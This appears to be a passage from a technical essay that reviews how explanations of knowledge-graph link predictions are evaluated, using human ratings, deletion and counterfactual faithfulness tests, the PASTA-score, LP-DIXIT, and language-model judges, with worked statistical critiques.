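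The experiments show that a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right, which is a problem for ratings. They don't prove that the explanations were unfaithful, because a model can reach a wrong answer through bad reasoning and describe that reasoning accurately.

There are reasons to doubt that human ratings track what the model relied on. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model writes its explanation by the same process that produces its answers, without access to a record of how it reached the answer it is explaining. Developers also train models to be coherent and helpful, which makes an explanation sound good whether or not it is accurate.

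The explanation methods in the royal family benchmark can return the wrong facts, but at least they return only facts that are in the graph. A language model could support a wrong answer about who someone's grandmother is by inventing a parent, and the sentence "she is her father's mother" would look as clear as if it were true.

### Checking what the model relied on

#### Planting a mechanism

If researchers know what a model uses, they can check whether an explanation method finds it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the researchers trained models on data with different amounts of noise, so they knew approximately which of two concepts mattered more to each model. They then asked 50 people to judge which concept was more important from the models' saliency maps. People were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were also about as likely to be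 very confident when wrong as when right, so their confidence would not have revealed the problem.

A similar test for family trees could add a meaningless predicate, such as hasToken, and give both spouses in most married couples in the training data the same token. If the network learned to predict marriages from shared tokens, a faithful explanation of those predictions would have to include the tokens. Raters would find that explanation ridiculous, so it would be a good test of whether a score rewards faithfulness.

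Planting a clue doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. Researchers should first confirm, as Dembinsky and colleagues did, that predictions get worse when they reassign the tokens at random. A method that finds an artificial clue may still miss the subtler patterns that networks learn from real data.

#### Deleting facts

Deletion tests work on any model, but a single deletion can be misleading. Suppose the network would predict the link from either *a* alone or *b* and *c* alone. Deleting *a* changes nothing, and neither does deleting *b* and *c*, because the other explanation is still there. Both explanations look irrelevant, although deleting all three facts would change the prediction. A second test, which keeps only the explanation and deletes the other facts, would show that each explanation is enough for the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this kind usually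 assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is often false.

Deleting a fact from the graph also doesn't delete what the network learned from it. The fact that Louis XIV is Marie Anne's father helped shape the network's weights during training, and removing the triple afterwards doesn't change them. Retraining without the fact is the cleanest solution, but doing so for every explanation takes a lot of computation, and random differences between training runs can hide the effect of one fact.

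Gradient Rollback offers an approximation. Each time a model trains on a triple *t*, it moves the vectors a little to reduce its error on that triple. The method records these moves and then reverses them:

vector without *t* ≈ final vector + Σᵢ ηᵢ × ∇Lᵢ(*t*)

Here ηᵢ is the size of training step *i*, and ∇Lᵢ(*t*) is the rate at which the error on *t* changes with the vector at that step. Training subtracts these terms, so adding them back removes the triple's direct effect. The result is approximate because the later steps would have been slightly different without *t*. Di Mauro and colleagues used this method with models that learn a vector for each entity and predicate directly. For an RGCN, researchers would also have to reverse the changes *t* caused to the matrices in its layers.

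How something is deleted also matters. Colin and colleagues mention the criticism that a deletion test favours explanation methods that use the same kind of deletion internally. GNNExplainer finds its explanations by weakening links, so a test that weakens links would probably favour it. Using two different tests would make this bias easier to see.

Language models are harder to test this way. Herrewijnen and colleagues explain that a model may still call a review positive after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion, because it can rely on general knowledge. It may also change its answer because of a missing comma, or give different answers to the same question. Repeating each test and comparing the results with those from harmless edits would show how much of a change is noise.

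#### Changing facts

Replacing a fact can be more informative than deleting it, because the explanation then predicts a particular new answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This answer would have been very unlikely if the feature had been unrelated to the state.

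For Marie Anne, researchers could replace Anne of Austria with another woman as Louis XIV's mother and retrain the network. They would also have to remove facts that reveal the original answer, such as the link between Marie Anne's brother and Anne of Austria. If the network then predicted the other woman as Marie Anne's grandmother, that would be strong evidence that it used the chain of parents. Simply deleting the fact that Anne of Austria was Louis XIV's mother would give weaker evidence, because the deletion could lower the prediction's score for many reasons, such as leaving Louis XIV with too few links.

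Šekrst and Geld stress that a test of an explanation must be independent of it. Their main example is a system that describes a language model's internal state in English and scores well if a second network can reconstruct the state from the description. A description can contain enough clues to identify the state and still be wrong about what the state does. Human ratings are independent of the explanation method, but they have a related weakness because the raters don't observe the model either.

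#### Randomizing the weights

An explanation of a trained network should usually change if we replace the network's weights with random numbers. *Saliency Cards* (2022) lists this check among the tests of whether a method responds to differences between models, and *xAI-CV* (2025) treats a method as unreliable if its maps stay the same.

This test would detect the program described earlier, which looks up the highest-weighted explanation without using the network and so would return the same explanation for a trained network, a random network, or no network. Researchers would need to compare explanations for many predictions, because a method that chooses among three explanations of a marriage could return the same one twice by chance.

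Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A method that picked facts using a meaningless function of the weights would pass, because its explanations would change with the weights, but they would still be worthless.

Another check is whether a method gives the same explanation for two models that make the same predictions, but this assumes that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption in much of the research. In Bogaert and colleagues' study, 100 copies of a French language model agreed on most of the texts, but the explanation method attributed their predictions to different words. The method could have been unreliable, or the copies could really have had different reasons.

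### Reporting clarity and faithfulness separately

Combining the measures into a single score would hide the differences that these checks reveal. Suppose one method's explanations have an average weight of 0.8, and deleting them lowers the network's probability by 0.05. Another's have an average weight of 0.4, and deleting them lowers it by 0.45. Averaging the two figures gives both methods 0.425, even though the first mostly returns clear explanations that the network didn't use and the second returns confusing ones that it did.

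*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a third quality alongside plausibility and faithfulness. For the family trees, a benchmark could report the average weight, the result of a deletion test, and how accurately people predict the network's output after seeing the explanations. The last is expensive, but researchers could measure it for a small sample of predictions.

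Faithfulness should also be treated as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies the model, so researchers can nearly always find a case where a method fails. They suggest measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. For example, a method might be faithful enough for predictions about marriages, where one reversed fact can account for the prediction, but not for those about grandparents, where the method has to find a chain of facts.

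Ratings are safer to use once a benchmark measures faithfulness separately. If deletion tests show that the network relied on several explanations to about the same degree, a method could return the one people find clearest. In the example with methods A and B, it would return *a* if the network used it, and *b* and *c* if it didn't.

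## Replacing raters with trained scorers and language models

Human ratings cover only the explanations that people saw. The royal family weights apply to anything the 41 or so rules produce, but a researcher who adds a rule about cousins, or wants to score an answer that no rule produces, needs another survey. Barile and colleagues doubt that datasets like this can grow very large, because building them takes so much manual work. Some researchers have therefore trained a network to predict ratings, and others have replaced human raters with a language model.

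### The PASTA-score

Kazmierczak and colleagues used the ratings in their PASTA dataset to train the PASTA-score, a program that estimates how people would rate an explanation of an image classifier's prediction. It first turns the explanation into a vector. For a saliency map, it lays the colours over the picture and passes the result through the image encoder of a vision-language model, a network trained on both pictures and text. For a list of concepts, it writes the concepts into a template sentence and passes that through the same model's text encoder. It then adds the class label to the vector, and a small network, the only part changed in training, turns this into a rating from 1 to 5.

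The inputs don't include the classifier, so two classifiers with the same label and the same map get the same score, even if the map is accurate for only one of them.

The training target is the most common of the five human ratings. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has three parts:

L = α × similarity loss + β × mean squared error + γ × ranking loss

Here α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The ranking loss matters because squared error can be nearly the same whether or not the predictions put the explanations in the right order. Suppose people rated two explanations 2 and 4. Predictions of 3 and 5 keep that order and have a mean squared error of 1. Predictions of 3.1 and 2.9 reverse it, but their mean squared error is only slightly higher, at 1.21.

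The dataset has 21,110 rated explanations per question, and every image appears with many explanation methods. With a random split, the network could learn that a certain image or method usually gets high ratings. Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore kept each image and each method on one side of the split, so the test uses new images and new methods. But the same 24 annotators supplied the ratings on both sides, so the results show only how well the network predicts those annotators' opinions.

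#### How well it predicts ratings

The table gives results for the version with the SigLIP encoder, which did best on the first question. The last column is my estimate of the error from always guessing the average rating, based on the published agreement figures.

| Question | Spearman, PASTA-score | Spearman, human rater | Squared error, PASTA-score | Squared error, guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
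| 1. Is this how I would explain it? | 0.501 | 0.844 | 0.99 | about 1.37 |
| 3. Is it easy to understand? | 0.247 | 0.722 | 0.84 | about 1.04 |
| 4. Could many people understand it? | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.84 | about 0.95 |
| 6. How much did it change after a strong change to the image? | 0.196 | 0.789 | 0.74 | about 0.73 |

With a correlation of 0.50, the score would order two explanations correctly about two times in three, if the ratings were roughly normally distributed. The human rater, at 0.84, would do so about five times in six. Comparing raters with the mode inflates the human figure, as explained earlier, but this probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

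The squared errors are misleading on their own. Question 6 has the lowest error in the table, but only because its ratings vary so little that always guessing the average would do about as well. Question 3 is perhaps the closest to what the royal family survey was meant to measure, and its score is weak.

As with the chatbot replies discussed earlier, averaging over many images would make the score more useful for comparing explanation methods than for judging one explanation. But averaging would not remove a consistent preference, such as one for a certain style of map.

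#### Choosing explanations by predicted rating

Kazmierczak and colleagues used the score to choose among saliency methods, taking the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each image. They then measured faithfulness correlation, which removes groups of pixels and checks whether the model's prediction falls most when the explanation had marked those pixels as important. The chosen explanations averaged 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 across all the methods. They conclude that the score can make explanations more interpretable without making them less faithful.

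A difference of 0.005, reported without a margin of error, is too little evidence for this conclusion. The faithfulness correlations printed for six explanations range from 0.033 to 0.098, so individual explanations vary far more than that. Both averages are also close to zero on a scale that runs up to 1, so there was little faithfulness to lose. The figures suggest that choosing explanations by predicted rating did no obvious harm on this one measure, but they don't show that the chosen explanations were faithful.

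Nobody rated the chosen explanations, which is a separate problem for the claim about interpretability. When a program picks the highest of a dozen or so uncertain predictions, it tends to pick one that is too high. New ratings would show how much of the apparent improvement was real.

#### Optimising for predicted ratings

In another experiment, they used the score to change the explanations themselves. RISE, an existing method, hides random parts of a picture and builds a saliency map from the masks that leave the classifier most confident. The researchers replaced the weight of each mask with:

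weight = λ × PASTA-score + (1 − λ) × classifier's confidence

This is ordinary RISE when λ is 0, and the classifier's confidence is not used when λ is 1. The paper prints the results for two pictures.

| Picture's label | λ | Predicted rating | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or hotel | 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 |
| Home or hotel | 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 |
| Home or hotel | 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 |
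| Renaissance | 0 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
| Renaissance | 0.7 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
| Renaissance | 1 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

With λ at 1, the maps began to highlight invented regions and leave out others. For the first picture, faithfulness fell by two thirds while the predicted rating rose by only 0.19 points. For the second, faithfulness hardly changed. Two pictures can't show how often this happens, but the formula makes the danger clear, because when λ is 1 nothing in it ties the map to what the classifier did. Kazmierczak and colleagues give the same warning.

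They also noticed that the score favours large highlighted areas. People may share this preference, or the network may have learned a bias that people don't have. Either way, optimisation will enlarge the highlighted areas to raise the score. The mixed setting of 0.7 looks safer, but its gains of 0.06 and 0.14 points are far smaller than the score's typical error of about one point.

A trained scorer would be hard to build for the royal family trees. PASTA has thousands of separately rated explanations, whereas the family survey has only one average rating for each of about 41 rules, which a network could memorise.

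### LP-DIXIT

A language model needs no training on ratings. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *LP-DIXIT*, use one to measure whether an explanation helps with guessing a predicted link. The language model sees an incomplete triple, such as (Princess Marie Anne, hasGrandparent, ?), and names the missing entity. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is:

F(q, x) = I(q, S(q, x)) − I(q, S(q, ∅))

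Here *q* is the incomplete triple, *x* is the explanation and ∅ means no explanation. S is the language model's guess, and I is 1 if the guess matches the link predictor's answer and 0 if it doesn't.

| Guess without the explanation | Guess with the explanation | F |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 (beneficial) |
| Right | Right | 0 (neutral) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 (neutral) |
| Right | Wrong | −1 (harmful) |

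The GRAINSACK library automates this procedure and reports the average F for each explanation method. It also reports how often each value of F occurs, because the average is 0 both for four neutral explanations and for two beneficial and two harmful ones.

A guess counts as wrong if it differs from the link predictor's answer, even if it is true. For example, Marie Anne had four grandparents. If the link predictor's answer is Anne of Austria and the language model outputs Louis XIII, the guess counts as wrong. An explanation that mentions Anne then gets credit for indicating which grandparent to name.

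#### The test on the French royalty ratings

To test whether a language model can replace human raters, Barile and colleagues compared F with the royal family ratings. F takes only three values, so they grouped the ratings into the three classes described earlier (−1, 0 and 1). The abstract of *LP-DIXIT* reports "an overall agreement" with user evaluations.

How much this means depends on the classes, and GRAINSACK calculates precision and recall for each one. For the bottom class, precision is the share of explanations with an F of −1 that people also rated in the bottom third or so, and recall is the share of those low-rated explanations that got an F of −1. The paper on the library defines these measures but gives no values. The raw results are public in Barile's *Results of LP-DIXIT experiments* (2025), and a table of agreement per class would be a useful addition.

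Recall for the bottom class is likely to be low, because an explanation gets −1 only if it turns a right guess into a wrong one. Every explanation in the dataset is correct, and even a clumsy correct explanation should seldom do that.

We can estimate an upper limit on agreement. Suppose each class has a third of the explanations, and the language model can answer 30% of the queries unaided, regardless of the rating. F can't be 1 for those queries and can't be −1 for the rest, so for any query there is one class it can't match, and agreement can't exceed 67%. If correct explanations never mislead the language model, the limit falls to 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or 57%. A language model that copied human behaviour perfectly would face the same limit, because it comes from how the test matches F to the ratings.

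#### What the quantile cuts do to the ratings

Quantile cuts can put a fairly well-rated explanation in the bottom class, or a poorly rated one in the top class if the others were rated lower still. The labels describe an explanation's position in the ranking, but the test uses them as judgements of harm and benefit.

The cut-offs also make sampling error matter more. A rule near a cut-off could easily change class in a second survey, and every explanation it produces would change with it.

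A better test would be to average F over all the explanations from each rule and calculate the rank correlation between these averages and the rules' weights. With 41 rules the result would be imprecise (a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.70), but it wouldn't depend on a choice of cutoff for the ratings.

#### Helping with a guess and being intuitive

Even a perfect test would compare two different qualities. The reversed marriage of Albert III and Richeza of Poland contains the answer to (Albert III, hasSpouse, ?), so it should get an F of 1 unless the language model can already answer correctly, but people may find it an odd explanation. Conversely, a language model can probably already name Louis XIV's father, in which case even the clearest explanation of that link would get 0, the same score as a useless one.

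LP-DIXIT is most naturally compared with people who do the same task. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) compares language models' guesses about another model's answers with human guesses from the same explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also gives the task to both people and language models. For the family trees, researchers could show people the incomplete triples with and without explanations and calculate F from their answers.

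Barile (2025), in *Neural-Semantic Methods for Link Prediction and Explanation in Knowledge Graphs*, plans to validate further against explanations and evaluations by experts and to study whether different evaluation protocols agree, both of which would help.

#### Explanations that contain the answer

d'Amato (2025), in *Link Prediction and Explanations on Knowledge Graphs*, explains the predicted link (Nick Mason, recordLabel, Capitol Records) with two facts: Mason's band is Pink Floyd, and Pink Floyd's label is Capitol Records. This is a good explanation. It also names the answer, so a language model could guess correctly by picking the only record label in sight.

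But a bad explanation can also prompt the right guess. ExplaiNE's rejected explanation of Albert's marriage was that Richeza had married Alfonso, which could well prompt the right guess because it names Richeza.

*ALMANACS* (2023) avoids the problem by showing the guesser explanations of other items, never of the item being guessed, so the guesser has to work out how the model behaves in general. For link prediction this would be a harder and quite different test, since an explanation about one family reveals little about who belongs to another. Removing every fact that names the answer isn't an option either, because a complete chain has to end at the answer.

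A control would be more practical, and GRAINSACK already includes one, a baseline that returns random facts about the missing entity. If this baseline scores nearly as well as a real explanation method, most of the method's benefit comes from naming the answer.

The control matters for LP-DIXIT's main finding that the most effective explanations consist of a single fact. CRIAGE, one of the single-fact methods in GRAINSACK, looks for facts that share their second entity with the prediction, and that entity is what the language model has to guess. A single fact that names it also gives the model fewer wrong names to choose from than a long list of facts does. Short explanations may be better, but this measure would probably favour them even if they weren't.

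*LPX-AbPoint* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, July 2026) used LP-DIXIT to compare explanation methods, describing it as a proxy for usefulness. The paper's new method, which can add hypothetical facts missing from the graph, did better than methods limited to known facts. Many of the hypothetical facts it considers directly link the two entities in the prediction, so they too contain the answer.

### Language models that ignore the explanation

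LP-DIXIT prompts a language model for the object that makes the triple true, rather than the object the network would predict. GRAINSACK also selects the links that the network ranked highest, for which the true answer and the network's answer should usually be the same. A language model can therefore do well using general knowledge and no information about the network.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found strong signs of this in text classification. They asked language models to predict a classifier's outputs on new texts, either with one of various kinds of explanation or with none. Half of the texts were ones the classifier had misclassified, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they matched at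 least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier.

Explanations added little. In a task about people's occupations, one method's explanation for "dentist" contained terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another's listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on that group of occupations. Explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally made the scores worse.

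Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" stops a language model from answering from general knowledge, but Poché and colleagues showed that it creates another shortcut. They made up an explanation method that only reveals which class each label stands for. This method beat every real method of its kind, even though it contains no information about how the classifier works.

Three of the four language models showed the same small gains from explanations, but the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern. GRAINSACK's example configurations use Llama 3.1, so its users should at least repeat their comparisons with other models. Agreement between models offers only limited reassurance, however, because the other three gave the same prediction about 85% of the time and are hardly independent.

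All four models had 15 billion parameters or fewer and did not reason before answering. Stronger models might use explanations better, but they would also have learned more about French royalty in training. Replacing the names with invented ones, or using artificial families such as those in FTREE, would remove that advantage. Poché and colleagues also recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes, which for link prediction would mean testing explanations of false links.

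### Language models as judges

A language model can also rate explanations directly. Oshchepkov and Tommasel, in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, had GPT-4.1-mini score explanations of song and film recommendations from 1 to 5. One of their recommenders suggested whatever was most popular, regardless of the user. Explanations from a fixed template stated this accurately, and for songs they scored 1.01 for transparency. When a language model with access to the user's profile wrote the explanations instead, transparency rose to between 3.40 and 3.71. Those explanations connected the song to the listener's tastes, which the recommender had not used.

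The judge received the user's profile, the recommended item and the explanation, but no information about how the recommender worked. The people who had to say why KGExplainer's model predicted a link also didn't know how the model worked, and like them, the judge favored the most convincing explanation.

It also gave nearly identical average scores for persuasiveness and satisfaction, which were supposed to be different qualities. For songs, the averages matched to two decimals in 14 of 15 comparisons, and for films they never differed by more than 0.03. Human ratings of these two qualities are also correlated, as Balog and Radlinski found, but a match this close suggests that the judge scored them as a single quality.

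Oshchepkov and Tommasel cite Zhang and co-authors, who found substantial agreement between strong language models and people on explanations of recommendations. Their own study used no human raters, so it can't show whether people would have been fooled in the same way. GPT-4.1-mini also wrote some of the explanations it judged. Language models often prefer their own writing, and they have well-known biases toward longer answers and answers in a particular position. A survey of family rules could reduce all three biases by using a judge that wrote none of the explanations, keeping the explanations equally short and shuffling their order.

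Researchers can also estimate a language model judge's biases and correct for them. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) assumes that each answer has an underlying human preference score and that the judge's rating differs from it in ways that depend on measurable features. Across six judges and two general benchmarks, the corrected ratings agreed more closely with human ratings. Neither benchmark covered explanations of a model, and estimating the correction still requires human ratings.

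If the reliability of a single rater is 0.2, as in the earlier example, one new person's ratings of the royal family rules would correlate with the 42 respondents' averages at about 0.43, and the average of five new people's ratings would correlate at about 0.71. A language model that reached 0.71 on rules it had not seen rated would be about as useful as five raters. Asking it a hundred times would not make it as useful as five hundred raters, because it would repeat the same biases each time.
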